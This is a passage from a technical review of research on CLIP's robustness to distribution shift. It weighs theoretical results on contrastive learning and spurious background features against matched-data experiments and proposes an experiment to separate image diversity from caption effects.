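The last column assumes one minority example in 2,001, captions that never mention the ground, and the plain class name as the prompt. When every caption describes the individual animal, no caption is just the class name, so the last row uses a description of an average cow as the prompt. In the other rows, richer captions do not help because the exact minimiser treats "cow" and a detailed description of a cow as unrelated texts. A real text encoder gives related captions similar vectors, so some of the benefit of richer captions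 would probably carry over to the plain prompt.

The favourable least-squares result also depends on clear photographs. Suppose the image shows the animal's value with added noise that the caption does not share, as in a blurred picture. With full captions and noise of variance 0.25, minority accuracy falls to 75%, although a classifier using only the animal could still reach 81%. With variance 1, it falls to 50%, compared with 76% using only the animal. Random noise in the captions does not have this effect, because it averages out of the covariances.

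Describing the ground in the captions also changes the result, because the second-order penalty then corrects for correlation between caption features as well. With full captions, the weights for a prompt that names only the animal become $(1, -1)$, as in the model of Van Assel and colleagues.

In all four columns, describing the animal in every caption is better than giving only its label, but the gain ranges from 16 to 84 points. The more robust loss also varies. At $\mu=1$, least squares beats the linearised loss only if more than 62% of captions describe the individual animal, while at $\mu=2$ the threshold is 24%. The predicted effect of captions therefore depends heavily on the simplified loss analysed, so a figure derived from any one loss is weak evidence about how much captions help a trained CLIP model.

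## Experiments that hold the training images fixed

The models compared on CounterAnimal were trained on different images, so the results could not isolate the effect of the contrastive objective. A matched-data ablation can, because it changes the loss or the form of supervision but keeps the training images the same. Most such experiments find that neither the contrastive objective nor captions add much effective robustness. Xue et al. and Kempf et al. report an advantage, but it is small or comes with lower accuracy on unshifted images.

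### ImageNet photographs with their original captions

Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, and an old release of ImageNet listed their web addresses. Fang and colleagues used the addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 of the 1.2 million training images. Every photograph in the resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has both a class label and the text its owner wrote.

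The theorems depend on what captions contain. In ImageNet-Captions, 94% of the texts include the class name. The tags include it for 74% of the images, the titles for 52% and the descriptions for 29%. The median text is 17 words long.

Fang and colleagues did not measure how often the texts describe an object's appearance or its background, but they print three examples. A photograph of a drake has the title "Reflected Duck" and tags that include lake, water and bird. The text for a rocking chair opens with a joke about someone's mother. The owner of a payphone picture wrote about 180 words, starting with a fondness for telephones. If these examples are typical, the captions name the class and sometimes the setting, but seldom describe how one duck differs from another. This would mean a low $\pi$ in the Gaussian model of cows and camels.

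### Captions against labels

Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on these image-text pairs. They also trained the same image encoder, with a linear layer on top, on the class labels. The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 31.5% for CLIP. They trained versions of both on smaller parts of the dataset, which can be used to compare the two at equal accuracy.

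| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 23.1% | 10.8% | 3.6% | 6.0% |
| Contrastive, Flickr captions, all images | 31.5% | 24.0% | 10.9% | 2.7% | 9.1% |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Labels, all images | 48.7% | 40.0% | 21.6% | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Contrastive, class-name captions, all images | 50.5% | 39.6% | 17.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |

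If we interpolate between the first and third rows, a classifier with 31.5% ImageNet accuracy would average about 12.1% on the four shifted datasets. The contrastive model averages 11.7%. Fang and colleagues conclude that language supervision does not make a model more robust when the training images are the same. OpenAI's CLIP models lie far above both trends.

The result on ObjectNet differs from the average. The contrastive model is about 2 points above the interpolated classifier on ObjectNet, but 1.0 to 1.4 points below it on the other three datasets. It is also ahead on ObjectNet at each of the other six training-set sizes that Fang and colleagues tried. Two points are very little compared with the gains of OpenAI's models, but ObjectNet is the shift for which spurious features are the most plausible cause of errors, because its backgrounds are random.

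The last row of the table comes from a contrastive model whose captions were templates such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. It was slightly more accurate than the classifier on ImageNet but less accurate on all four shifted datasets, by 4.2 points on ImageNet-R and 1.9 on ObjectNet. So in this experiment, contrastive training with captions that contained only labels produced a somewhat less robust model than ordinary classification did.

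A small dataset might teach the text encoder too little about language. Fang and colleagues tested this by starting from OpenAI's text encoder, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and training a new image encoder on ImageNet-Captions. With the text encoder frozen, ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

### More text about the same photographs

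Fang and colleagues also trained models on parts of the Flickr text, using nearly all the images each time. ImageNet accuracy was 26.2% with titles alone, 27.8% with titles and descriptions, and 31.5% with titles, descriptions and tags. The title-only model averaged 10.3% on the four shifted datasets. A model trained on the full text of fewer images would average about 9.8% at the same ImageNet accuracy. Longer captions therefore improved ordinary accuracy but not effective robustness.

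This is a weak test of caption richness, because much of what the extra text added was the class name. Titles alone include that name for about half the images, whereas Xue and colleagues assume in both of their data models that every caption identifies the class.

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, instead deleted every caption word that did not occur in the prompt or the class names. They trained on a balanced 100-class version of ImageNet-Captions, to which they had added over 50,000 newly labelled photographs. Deleting the words lowered accuracy from 57.4% to 47.6% on unshifted images and from 21.7% to 17.7% on shifted ones. The ratio of shifted to unshifted accuracy hardly changed, from 0.378 to 0.372. This ratio is a crude measure when unshifted accuracy differs by 10 points, but there is no sign in it that the deleted words had made the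 model especially robust.

The drop in accuracy is consistent with the success of class-name templates in the experiment by Fang and colleagues. A template gives every image its correct class name, whereas deleting words keeps only the class names that the owners happened to write.

Richer text did help with a different problem, class imbalance, in Wen's study, which also used ImageNet-Captions. As the captions became more descriptive, a class's accuracy depended less on how many training images it had. But part of CLIP's advantage on unbalanced data came from training on fewer classes at a time, not from language. A batch of 1,024 pairs contains only about 600 of the 1,000 classes, so CLIP never chooses among all of them at once during training. When Wen trained an ordinary classifier with a random subset of the classes as possible answers at each step, it became about as robust to imbalance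 as CLIP with class-name captions.

### Learning from the images first

Experiments on ImageNet-Captions cannot explain the robustness of OpenAI's models, because no model trained on it was very robust. Fang and colleagues therefore used YFCC-15M, a set of 14.8 million Flickr images with English text, on which CLIP training does produce effective robustness. They asked whether a model that hardly used the text could match that robustness.

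For their alternative, they first trained a network on all the images with SimCLR, the image-only contrastive method. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.7 million images whose text matched exactly one class, and trained the network to predict that class. Both models used a ViT-B/16.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average under shift |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9% | 19.9% |
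| SimCLR, then labels found in the captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

For both models, accuracy under shift is about 53% of ImageNet accuracy, and both are more robust than models trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues infer that the added robustness comes from the variety of the training images. On this account, captions help indirectly, because they let researchers train on varied web images without labelling them.

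The comparison shows that the model does not need most of the text, but does not rule out a benefit from contrastive training, since SimCLR is also contrastive. In an earlier version of the recipe, the classifier's accuracy was 15.0% when training sampled images at random and 32.1% when it sampled classes equally. This fits Wen's finding that ordinary classifiers are less robust than CLIP to unbalanced data.

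### Prompts and image-only models

Fang and colleagues also ran over a hundred experiments with different prompts on a trained CLIP model. They varied the class names, the number of synonyms and the templates, and sometimes surrounded the class name with random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing in random guesses would have had the same effect, because random guessing is as accurate under distribution shift as without it.

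In the theorems, the prompt matters because it can leave out the background. The experiments do not test this mechanism, because none of these prompts deliberately added or balanced backgrounds. They do rule out ordinary changes of wording as the source of CLIP's robustness.

Fang and colleagues also evaluated models trained on ImageNet with SimCLRv2, SimSiam and SwAV, three considerably different methods that learn by matching altered copies of images. All the models had little or no effective robustness. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image and is not contrastive, did somewhat better but remained far below CLIP. An image-only model needs labels before it can classify anything, so these results do not show how its encoder would perform with a zero-shot classifier.

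### Matched comparisons at higher accuracy

Most of the models in these experiments were poor classifiers, and the trend among them may not continue among good ones. To reach higher accuracy with moderate amounts of data, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde restricted the task to 100 ImageNet classes. They trained contrastive and label-based ResNet-50 models on the same collections of images. The label-based models used human labels where these existed and otherwise labels found by searching the captions. The table gives accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and average accuracy over four shifted versions.

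| Training images | Contrastive, unshifted | Contrastive, shifted | Labels, unshifted | Labels, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 124,000 | 57.4% | 21.7% | 80.1% | 33.3% |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION, 713,000 | 53.0% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet and YFCC, 2.4 million | 66.8% | 27.2% | 55.3% | 18.1% |

Which objective did better depended on the data and how clean the labels were. With mostly clean labels, the classifier did much better on both kinds of test. The contrastive model did better on both when trained on a large amount of YFCC data, whose labels are noisy and mostly belong to classes outside the test. The two models' unshifted accuracy differs by 11 to 30 points in each row of the table, so we can't tell from these results which objective has more effective robustness.

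Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, trained a ResNet-50 classifier on 2.4 million labelled images. It reached 92.7% on the unshifted test and averaged 70.2% under shift, which they describe as comparable to OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, trained on 400 million pairs. The contrastive loss gave no advantage in robustness at any scale in their controlled experiments. The result holds for 100 fairly distinct classes, and captions still influenced the training set, because a text search selected many of the images.

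In the 2023 study, accuracy under shift also varied with the model, which qualifies the view that the training images determine nearly everything. Trained on the same 1.2 million images, a small vision transformer averaged 46.4% under shift and the ResNet-50 65.5%. Part of that gap reflects the transformer's lower unshifted accuracy, 82.3% against 90.8%.

### Small networks on frozen CLIP encoders

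Xue and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with photographs from COCO and from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with cleaned-up captions. To save computation, they froze OpenAI's image and text encoders and trained a small three-layer network on top of each with the CLIP loss. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the frozen image encoder with class labels. They tested the models on unseen images from the training collection and on six versions of ImageNet, including the original. They used 11 network widths, from 16 to 8,192, which gave a trend for each method.

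On both collections, the contrastive models lay above the trend of the label-trained ones, which by the usual definition is an advantage in effective robustness. With Conceptual Captions, this also held for three other CLIP image encoders. However, the contrastive models were less accurate than the label-trained ones on unshifted images and only about as accurate under shift. Xue and colleagues expect a larger advantage with more training data, but they did not test this.

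OpenAI had already trained the image encoder on 400 million image-text pairs, so the experiment shows which way of training the added network better preserves existing robustness, not whether the contrastive loss creates robustness in an encoder trained from scratch. The result resembles OpenAI's finding that a linear classifier fitted with ImageNet labels gained no average accuracy under distribution shift.

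In the same frozen setting, Xue and colleagues replaced the captions with class labels, and robustness fell on both collections. This is the best evidence from real photographs for the benefit of captions, because the images, encoders and contrastive loss stayed the same. But the captions may have helped through either of the proposed mechanisms, or because they resemble the text that OpenAI's encoders learned from.

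Xue and colleagues tested intra-class contrasting by removing comparisons between images and captions of the same class from the loss. This made no evident difference with the small networks. When they trained whole CLIP models from scratch on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the data, removing the comparisons reduced robustness. They suggest that the small networks had too little capacity to respond to the change. Alternatively, the frozen encoders may have already benefited from same-class comparisons during OpenAI's training. The from-scratch experiment supports the proposed mechanism, but it doesn't show that CLIP is more robust than supervised learning, because it compares two versions of the contrastive loss and includes no label-trained model.

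### Photographs, sketches and clip art

Kempf and colleagues compared CLIP with supervised classifiers in experiments on image styles. They combined ImageNet-Captions with DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. The test used 15 classes in one style, and training included either no other styles or all styles except the tested one. The table gives the accuracies for ResNet-50 models.

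| Tested style | Photographs only, CLIP | Photographs only, labels | Other styles added, CLIP | Other styles added, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 20.3% | 17.6% | 27.4% | 30.8% |
| Infographics | 11.8% | 10.9% | 13.6% | 14.5% |
| Paintings | 34.1% | 32.6% | 33.8% | 35.7% |
| Doodles | 0.8% | 0.7% | 4.8% | 10.1% |
| Sketches | 19.5% | 15.0% | 30.1% | 27.4% |

When both were trained on photographs alone, CLIP was slightly more accurate than the classifier on every style. When training included other styles, the classifier was more accurate on all but sketches. Adding those styles raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points for CLIP and 12.4 for the classifier, far more than the difference between the two methods. This is consistent with Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the variety of the images matters most.

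CLIP had a clearer advantage when training also included images in the tested style, but only of other classes. On sketches of classes not seen as sketches in training, CLIP scored 28.1% and the classifier 22.2%. Switching to training sketches of classes that were not possible answers had raised CLIP's accuracy by 8.8 points. The same switch raised the classifier's by 7.9, so captions are not necessary for this kind of improvement.

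Kempf and colleagues plot shifted against unshifted accuracy and find CLIP slightly more robust overall. They suggest rich captions as the reason but did not test this. The images from DomainNet had no rich captions, only templates with the class name, half of which also named the style. The other photographs had text from Flickr.

Kempf and colleagues did test captions that leave out the style. When half the captions included style words, the model's representations of doodles were clearly separate from those of other images. Without style words, the two were much better aligned, which is the direction predicted by Cai and colleagues' theorem on omitted features. But accuracy on classes never seen as doodles fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. Kempf and colleagues found that the network still processed doodles differently in its earlier layers, even though the final representations were more alike.

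### Descriptive captions and recaptioned images

The strongest evidence for descriptive captions comes from how well representations transfer to other tasks. In *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?*, Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) compared CLIP with SimCLR using the same images, image encoder and random alterations. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on it for each of 12 tasks, such as recognising aircraft, flowers or food.

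When trained on COCO's 120,000 images, SimCLR averaged 56.0% accuracy and CLIP averaged 57.5%. COCO has five captions per image, and choosing one at random at each step raised CLIP's accuracy to 61.3%. CLIP's advantage depended on the captions and the amount of data. With fewer than about 500,000 images from YFCC, whose captions are mostly unedited Flickr titles, CLIP did worse than SimCLR.

To find out whether the captions or the images caused this, Santurkar and colleagues used the captioning model BLIP to write new captions for 100,000 images from each of two collections.

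| Training | Conceptual Captions | YFCC |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, no captions | 55.9% | 55.5% |
| CLIP, original captions | 53.1% | 34.7% |
| CLIP, one BLIP caption per image | 53.7% | 54.8% |
| CLIP, five BLIP captions per image | 57.8% | 58.8% |

New captions for the same images improved accuracy by 20 points on YFCC. One new caption per image made little difference on Conceptual Captions, whose original text was already descriptive.

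They also generated captions for COCO from its object labels. Accuracy was 59.2% with captions that named every labelled object and 57.7% with captions that named a random subset. Naming more of the objects resembles raising $\pi$ in the second data model of Xue and colleagues, where a caption's mention of a tree behind a wolf helps the model recognise trees.

However, none of these figures measure effective robustness. The linear classifier is trained on labelled images from each new task and tested on other images from the same task, so relying on backgrounds may even help.

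Feuer, Joshi and Hegde address the question more directly by recaptioning fixed images and testing the models under shift. On their 100-class ImageNet data, combining BLIP captions with the original titles made no difference. On images from OpenImages, combining BLIP captions, human-written captions and titles improved performance by 10%. A search of the Flickr captions had found the correct label for fewer than 10% of those images, so the new captions may have helped mainly by naming the object. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde similarly suggest that machine-written captions act as a kind of label. A general gain in accuracy would also raise accuracy under shift, even if effective robustness did not change.

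A direct test of the theorems on caption richness would train models on the same photographs with two sets of captions, both naming the class but only one describing the individual object. It would compare the models' accuracy under shift at equal unshifted accuracy. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this. The related study *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions* (2026) tests models fine-tuned with generated captions on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set of small images, and on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It attributes better generalisation to the richer captions, but corruptions such as blur and noise do not change which background goes with which class.

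## Whether the theorems conflict with the matched-data results

The theorems and the matched-data ablations can all be correct. Each theorem holds for data with particular properties, and no ablation measured whether its photographs and captions had those properties. The table lists the assumptions and predictions of each analysis.

| Analysis | Compared with | Encoder and loss | Captions | Prompt | Features | Predicted result |
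|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and colleagues, cows and camels | Classifier trained on labels | Linear, linearised loss | Class and ground, with or without the animal's variation | Leaves out the ground | Equal strength, animal varies more | More robust, especially with rich captions |
| Xue and colleagues, trees and leaves | Classifier trained on labels | Linear, linearised loss | Own class, plus some features of other classes | Names only the core feature | Spurious feature stronger, no noise | 100% against 50%, if captions mention enough |
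| Wang and colleagues | Nothing | Linear, linearised loss | Everything | Leaves out the ground | Ground about 1.5 times as strong, animal varies more | Most minority examples wrong |
| Huang and colleagues | Image-only contrastive learning | One ReLU layer, softmax loss without same-class pairs | Clearer class signal than the image | None (classifier fitted to labels) | Random noise, no spurious feature | Learns the signal instead of the noise |
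| Cai and colleagues | Nothing | Flexible, idealised loss | Always omit, or sometimes misstate, certain features | None | Any strength, correlation allowed | Ignores those features |
| Mehta and Harchaoui | Best direct classifier | Any, ideal prediction | Any | Any, with a penalty for bias | Not specified | Close to the direct classifier if captions and prompts are good |

The two theorems of Xue and colleagues are the only ones that compare image-text contrastive learning with a classifier trained on labels, the main comparison in the ablations. Any conflict is therefore between these theorems and Fang and colleagues' finding that, when the images stay the same, neither language nor the contrastive loss adds much robustness.

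### What "provably" covers

Xue and colleagues believe there is a conflict. They cite Fang and colleagues' finding and reply that they show "provably" that diverse images are not the only cause of CLIP's robustness. Their proofs show only that, on some distributions, contrastive training gives a more robust classifier than training on labels. To apply this result to CLIP, one must also know that CLIP's training data resemble such a distribution. OpenAI has not released those data, and Xue and colleagues did not estimate the strength or variance of features in any web dataset.

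The theorems contradict the statement in Wang and colleagues' abstract that the CLIP objective cannot offer additional robustness, since an existence proof can refute a claim that something never happens. But Fang and colleagues claimed only that the loss and the captions contributed little to the robustness they measured, and a proof about a constructed distribution cannot refute that.

The theorems also leave out the rival explanation, image diversity. In the Gaussian model of cows and camels, the natural measure of diversity is the share of training images in which an animal stands on unusual ground. The supervised theorem assumes that this share is at most one in 2,001. The table shows how accuracy on minority examples changes as the share rises, for a ground as strong as the animal and $\sigma_c = 1$. The label-trained classifier in the table is the most accurate one for the training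 distribution.

| Share of training images with unusual ground | Trained on labels | Contrastive, labels as captions | Contrastive, full captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,001 | 0.3% | 50.0% | 69.1% |
| 5% | 31.8% | 54.0% | 70.9% |
| 25% | 67.4% | 69.1% | 77.3% |

More varied images alone raise the label-trained classifier from 0.3% to 67.4%, about as much as switching to contrastive training with full captions does on the least varied images. They also shrink the contrastive model's lead from 69 points to 10. The theoretical model is therefore compatible with Fang and colleagues' explanation and predicts that the contrastive advantage shrinks as images become more diverse. It is unclear where web data fall in this table. Wang and colleagues' search of LAION-5B found one polar bear on grass for every 17 on snow, which would be close to the middle row, but that ratio comes from only 18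 pictures of one species.

Several explanations could reconcile the theorems with how little the ablations found. Each should also be judged by whether it still lets the theorems explain CLIP's own robustness, and most do not.

### Captions with too little detail

The Flickr texts in ImageNet-Captions usually name the class but seldom seem to describe the individual object. Xue and colleagues' theory predicts that language helps little with captions like that. Santurkar and colleagues note that people who post a photograph tend to add what a viewer cannot see rather than repeat what is visible, which may explain such captions. When they used BLIP to score how well captions matched their images, COCO scored highest, followed by Conceptual Captions and then YFCC. For transfer to other tasks, one COCO pair helped about as much as two pairs from Conceptual Captions or five from YFCC.

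Fang and colleagues made a small improvement to the Flickr texts by putting a template with the class name in front of each one. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 34.7%, but the models stayed on the same robustness trend. Missing class names were therefore not the main problem, though missing descriptions still could be.

This explanation also applies to CLIP, which is a problem because CLIP models trained on YFCC show effective robustness even though YFCC had the least descriptive captions of the three collections. Their robustness evidently does not require descriptive captions. In the linearised model, the effect of such captions depends on their share of the data, not their number, so millions of good descriptions would help little if they were rare in a web collection of 400 million pairs. If 1% of captions described the individual animal, accuracy on minority examples would be 50.4%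 instead of 50.0%. A nonlinear encoder might learn more from a small descriptive subset, but none of the theorems shows this.

Poor captions also cannot fully explain the null result. In the Gaussian model with the linearised loss, contrastive training beats the supervised bound by at least 17 points even when the captions are only labels. Fang and colleagues tested that case on the full ImageNet training set, using templates as captions. Their model reached 76.6% accuracy, close to the usual 77.2% for a ResNet-50 classifier, and was about as robust as a classifier. So this prediction failed with exactly the captions the theory assumes, although ImageNet may not meet the theorem's other conditions.

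### Too few classes

The theorem about trees and leaves requires many classes. In Xue and colleagues' example, where the spurious feature is ten times as strong as the core feature, the theorem requires 3,586 classes, but ImageNet-Captions has only 999. Feuer and colleagues used 100 in their experiments. With 100 classes, $\beta = 1/3$ and captions that report everything, the guarantee holds only if the spurious feature is less than 1.8 times as strong as the core feature.

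This could explain why the ablations showed no benefit from inter-class sharing, but it cannot explain why they showed none from intra-class contrasting, because the Gaussian model has only two classes.

CLIP's training data cover far more concepts than ImageNet, which seems to favour the theory. Wen found that CLIP could benefit from YFCC images outside the ImageNet classes, which a supervised classifier could not use because they had no label. However, Wen measured robustness to class imbalance, not to spurious features, and the extra concepts came with extra images.

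The size of CLIP's vocabulary does not explain its robustness. In the theorem, robustness depends on how many other features each caption mentions, and there is no reason for that number to grow as a dataset covers more classes.

### Backgrounds that are too strong

Another possibility under Wang and colleagues' theorem is that backgrounds in real photographs are strong enough to make the contrastive model fail. The experiments with smaller objects and with backgrounds removed suggest that backgrounds affect CLIP, but did not measure the ratio $\mu$ in the theorem.

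When the background is strong ($\mu = 2$), the contrastive model trained on full captions still beats the most accurate label-trained classifier, so a strong background alone is not enough to make the two equally robust. That lead disappears when the captions contain only labels. Strong backgrounds combined with uninformative captions would therefore produce the null result that Fang and colleagues found.

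They would also make CLIP fragile, since its training images are photographs with similar backgrounds. The theory could still allow for a robust CLIP if backgrounds on the web were less predictable than those in ImageNet, but this reconciliation would attribute the robustness to the diversity of the images, as Fang and colleagues do.

### Shifts that break no correlation

Two of the four shifted datasets that Fang and colleagues averaged, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, mainly change the style of the image. In a training set made up almost entirely of photographs, every class has the same style, so style doesn't predict the class. Style is therefore not a spurious feature as the theorems define it, so they make no prediction about sketches.

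Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) provide good evidence that robustness to style has a simpler cause. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, renditions (such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous, and used these labels to train classifiers to sort a deduplicated LAION-400M. At least 7.9% of its images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. They then trained CLIP models on three sets of 57 million image-text pairs.

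| Training set | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

All three models used the contrastive loss and web captions. Including renditions in the training set nearly doubled accuracy on renditions and hardly changed accuracy on natural images. On the average of ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs that an ImageNet classifier got wrong), the model trained only on natural images was as far above the ImageNet trend as other LAION models. It lost most of that advantage on sketches and other renditions.

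This partly helps the theorems, because half of the average in Fang and colleagues' comparison did not test them. They still have to explain CLIP's robustness on natural photographs, for which the natural-only experiment leaves both captions and varied photographs as possible causes. ObjectNet is the most relevant of these datasets, and the contrastive model trained on ImageNet-Captions was about 2 points ahead on it. But ObjectNet varies object rotation and viewpoint as well as background, so even that lead may have nothing to do with spurious features.

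This reconciliation is the most favorable to the theory. It removes much of the evidence against the theorems and leaves something for them to explain, but it provides no evidence that they explain it.

### Label-trained networks that beat the bound

The supervised bound of one third on minority examples holds only under demanding conditions. If ordinary networks rely less on the background than the bound implies, contrastive training has less room to improve on them.

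Wang and colleagues' results for ImageNet classifiers on the hard photographs of CounterAnimal suggest the same. Choosing among 1,000 classes, a ResNet-50 got 66.1% right, a ViT-B/16 75.0% and the large ConvNeXt-L 81.5%. Even AlexNet, a much weaker network, got 39.2%. These results do not refute the bound, because Wang and colleagues used CLIP's errors to decide which photographs counted as hard, and the backgrounds in those photographs may not have been rare in ImageNet. But they show that label-trained networks can recognise most animals against backgrounds that make CLIP less accurate.

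The theorem predicts a large gap between supervised and contrastive training, but neither setting shows one. In the natural setting, the supervised networks did better than the theorem suggests. In the artificial setting, ColoredCOCO, supervised training did collapse, but contrastive fine-tuning mostly did too, which is worse than the theorem suggests.

If this is why the ablations found no advantage, it counts against the theory as an account of CLIP. Effective robustness compares CLIP with trained ImageNet classifiers, not with the idealised learner in the proof, so a theorem whose baseline is too weak will overstate how much of CLIP's lead comes from the loss and the captions.

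### Gains too small to detect

A real benefit might also be too small for the ablations to detect. If a quarter of captions describe the individual object, the Gaussian model with the linearised loss predicts 77.2% accuracy in the shifted test, compared with 73.9% if captions are only labels. If only one class in five were linked this strongly to its background, the average gain would be about 0.7 points.

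Kempf and colleagues trained three models for each condition, and accuracy typically varied by about a percentage point between runs. If the standard deviation is 1 point, two methods have to differ by more than about 2.3 points before the difference is clearly more than chance. CLIP's lead on sketches after training on photographs alone, 19.5% against 15.0%, is large enough, but a gain of 0.7 points would not be. Improvements are even harder to detect when accuracy is low. The main ImageNet-Captions model got 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so improving that by a tenth would add 0.3 points.

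ImageNet-Captions may also be too small to show a benefit from captions, since it has slightly fewer images than the roughly 500,000 from Flickr that CLIP needed to match SimCLR in experiments by Santurkar and colleagues. But starting from OpenAI's text encoder did not improve effective robustness, so a badly trained text encoder is probably not the whole explanation.

One larger comparison avoids several of these problems. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, an image-only method, on the same 10 million web images with the same ViT-B/16 architecture, then fitted a linear classifier to each encoder. CLIP and DINO were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (65.8% and 66.4%) and on ImageNetV2 (53.0% and 53.5%). From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for CLIP and 6.1 for DINO. Captions added no robustness in this experiment,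 which used more than 20 times as many images as ImageNet-Captions contains.

Captions did change what the encoder learned. CLIP was 20.6 points more accurate than DINO at telling car models apart and 9.3 points better on bird species, though 2 points worse on flowers. Liu and colleagues inspected pairs of images on which the encoders disagreed and found CLIP more sensitive to the kind of object and DINO to colours and styles. These results support an intermediate step in Xue and colleagues' argument, that captions help an encoder represent differences between similar objects, but this did not make CLIP more robust.

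Xue and colleagues reply, fairly, that a linear classifier trained on labels loses the benefit of zero-shot classification. Liu and colleagues' figures for published models are consistent with this. With a fitted classifier, OpenAI's CLIP lost 10.6 points between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the same as DINO trained on ImageNet, whereas zero-shot CLIP models lost about 6. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit in the fitted classifiers on these tests, but not one that appears only with prompts.

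The ablations could all have missed a small robustness gain, but it would explain little of CLIP's robustness. CLIP halves the usual drop on ImageNetV2, which is a much larger effect than these experiments could have missed. The theory could explain more of that effect only if the gain grew with the amount of data, as Xue and colleagues expect. There is not much reason to expect this, because randomly subsampling a training set generally changes accuracy but not effective robustness.

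### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would train many models on one fixed set of photographs and change only the captions. Given the results of Santurkar and colleagues, the set should have well over 500,000 images, each labeled with its background. The classes should also have unambiguous names, so that confusion over names doesn't obscure the comparison. *From What to How* identified over 220 failures of CLIP, and many involved names with two meanings or compound names such as "Egyptian cat".

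Every caption would name the class. The sets would differ in the share of captions that also describe the individual animal, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25%. For a background as strong as the animal, the linearised loss predicts that most of the gain comes by 50%, while the least-squares version predicts almost none by 25% and a steep rise after that. If only image diversity matters, the share should make no difference.

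Further sets of captions would isolate the mechanisms:

- Unrelated text of the same length would show whether longer captions help for some other reason.
- Descriptions of the ground should make no difference according to Xue and colleagues, but reduce robustness according to Cai and colleagues.
- Mentions of other classes' objects in the background would test inter-class sharing.
- Descriptions of breed and of colour should be separate, because the Gaussian theorem covers only variation that makes an animal look more or less like its class.

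The comparison with labels needs two supervised models, one that predicts only the class and one that uses an ordinary classification loss to predict every attribute the captions mention. If the second model matched the contrastive one, the benefit would come from the extra information rather than the contrastive loss. Both supervised models should copy CLIP's training as closely as possible. Wen's study is a good precedent because its supervised models used the same weak image augmentations as CLIP, rescaled their features to unit length and learned a temperature.

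Feature strength is harder to measure, because a deep network has no single number that corresponds to $\mu$. Instead, one could train small networks on either the cut-out animals or the backgrounds alone, and compare how many images each needs to predict the class. One could then enlarge or shrink the animals and repeat the main experiment. As the background grows, the contrastive model should get sharply worse under the linearised loss but not under the least-squares version. The experiment should also vary the share of animals on unusual ground, since the theory predicts that a more balanced training set reduces the contrastive advantage.

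In the Gaussian model, two noise-free linear classifiers with the same accuracy on unshifted data put the same relative weight on the ground, so they are equally accurate on minority examples too. Matching the models' unshifted accuracies by adjusting regularisation could therefore erase the difference under study. It would be better to train each method on several random fractions of the images and compare the whole curves, reporting accuracy on minority examples separately. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, detecting a true difference of 1 point four times out of five takes about 16 runs per method.

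Experiments should test each contrastive model with plain class names, with prompts that balance the backgrounds, and with a classifier fitted to labels. Prompts that resemble the training captions are also worth including. In *MultiModal Fine-tuning with Synthetic Captions*, replacing generated captions with templates at test time made performance significantly worse, so a model trained on rich captions could look weak because the prompts were too short.

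A positive result would still show only that captions can help on photographs of this kind. Testing whether captions explain CLIP's robustness would require removing them from the training of a model that is already robust. The natural images that Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected from LAION are suitable, because CLIP models trained on them keep their advantage on natural shifts. Retraining on the same images, with each caption reduced to the names of the objects it mentions, would test how much description contributes. Training a model to predict those names with a classification loss would test how much the contrastive objective contributes. If both models remained as robust on ObjectNet as the original, the images would be the only remaining explanation.
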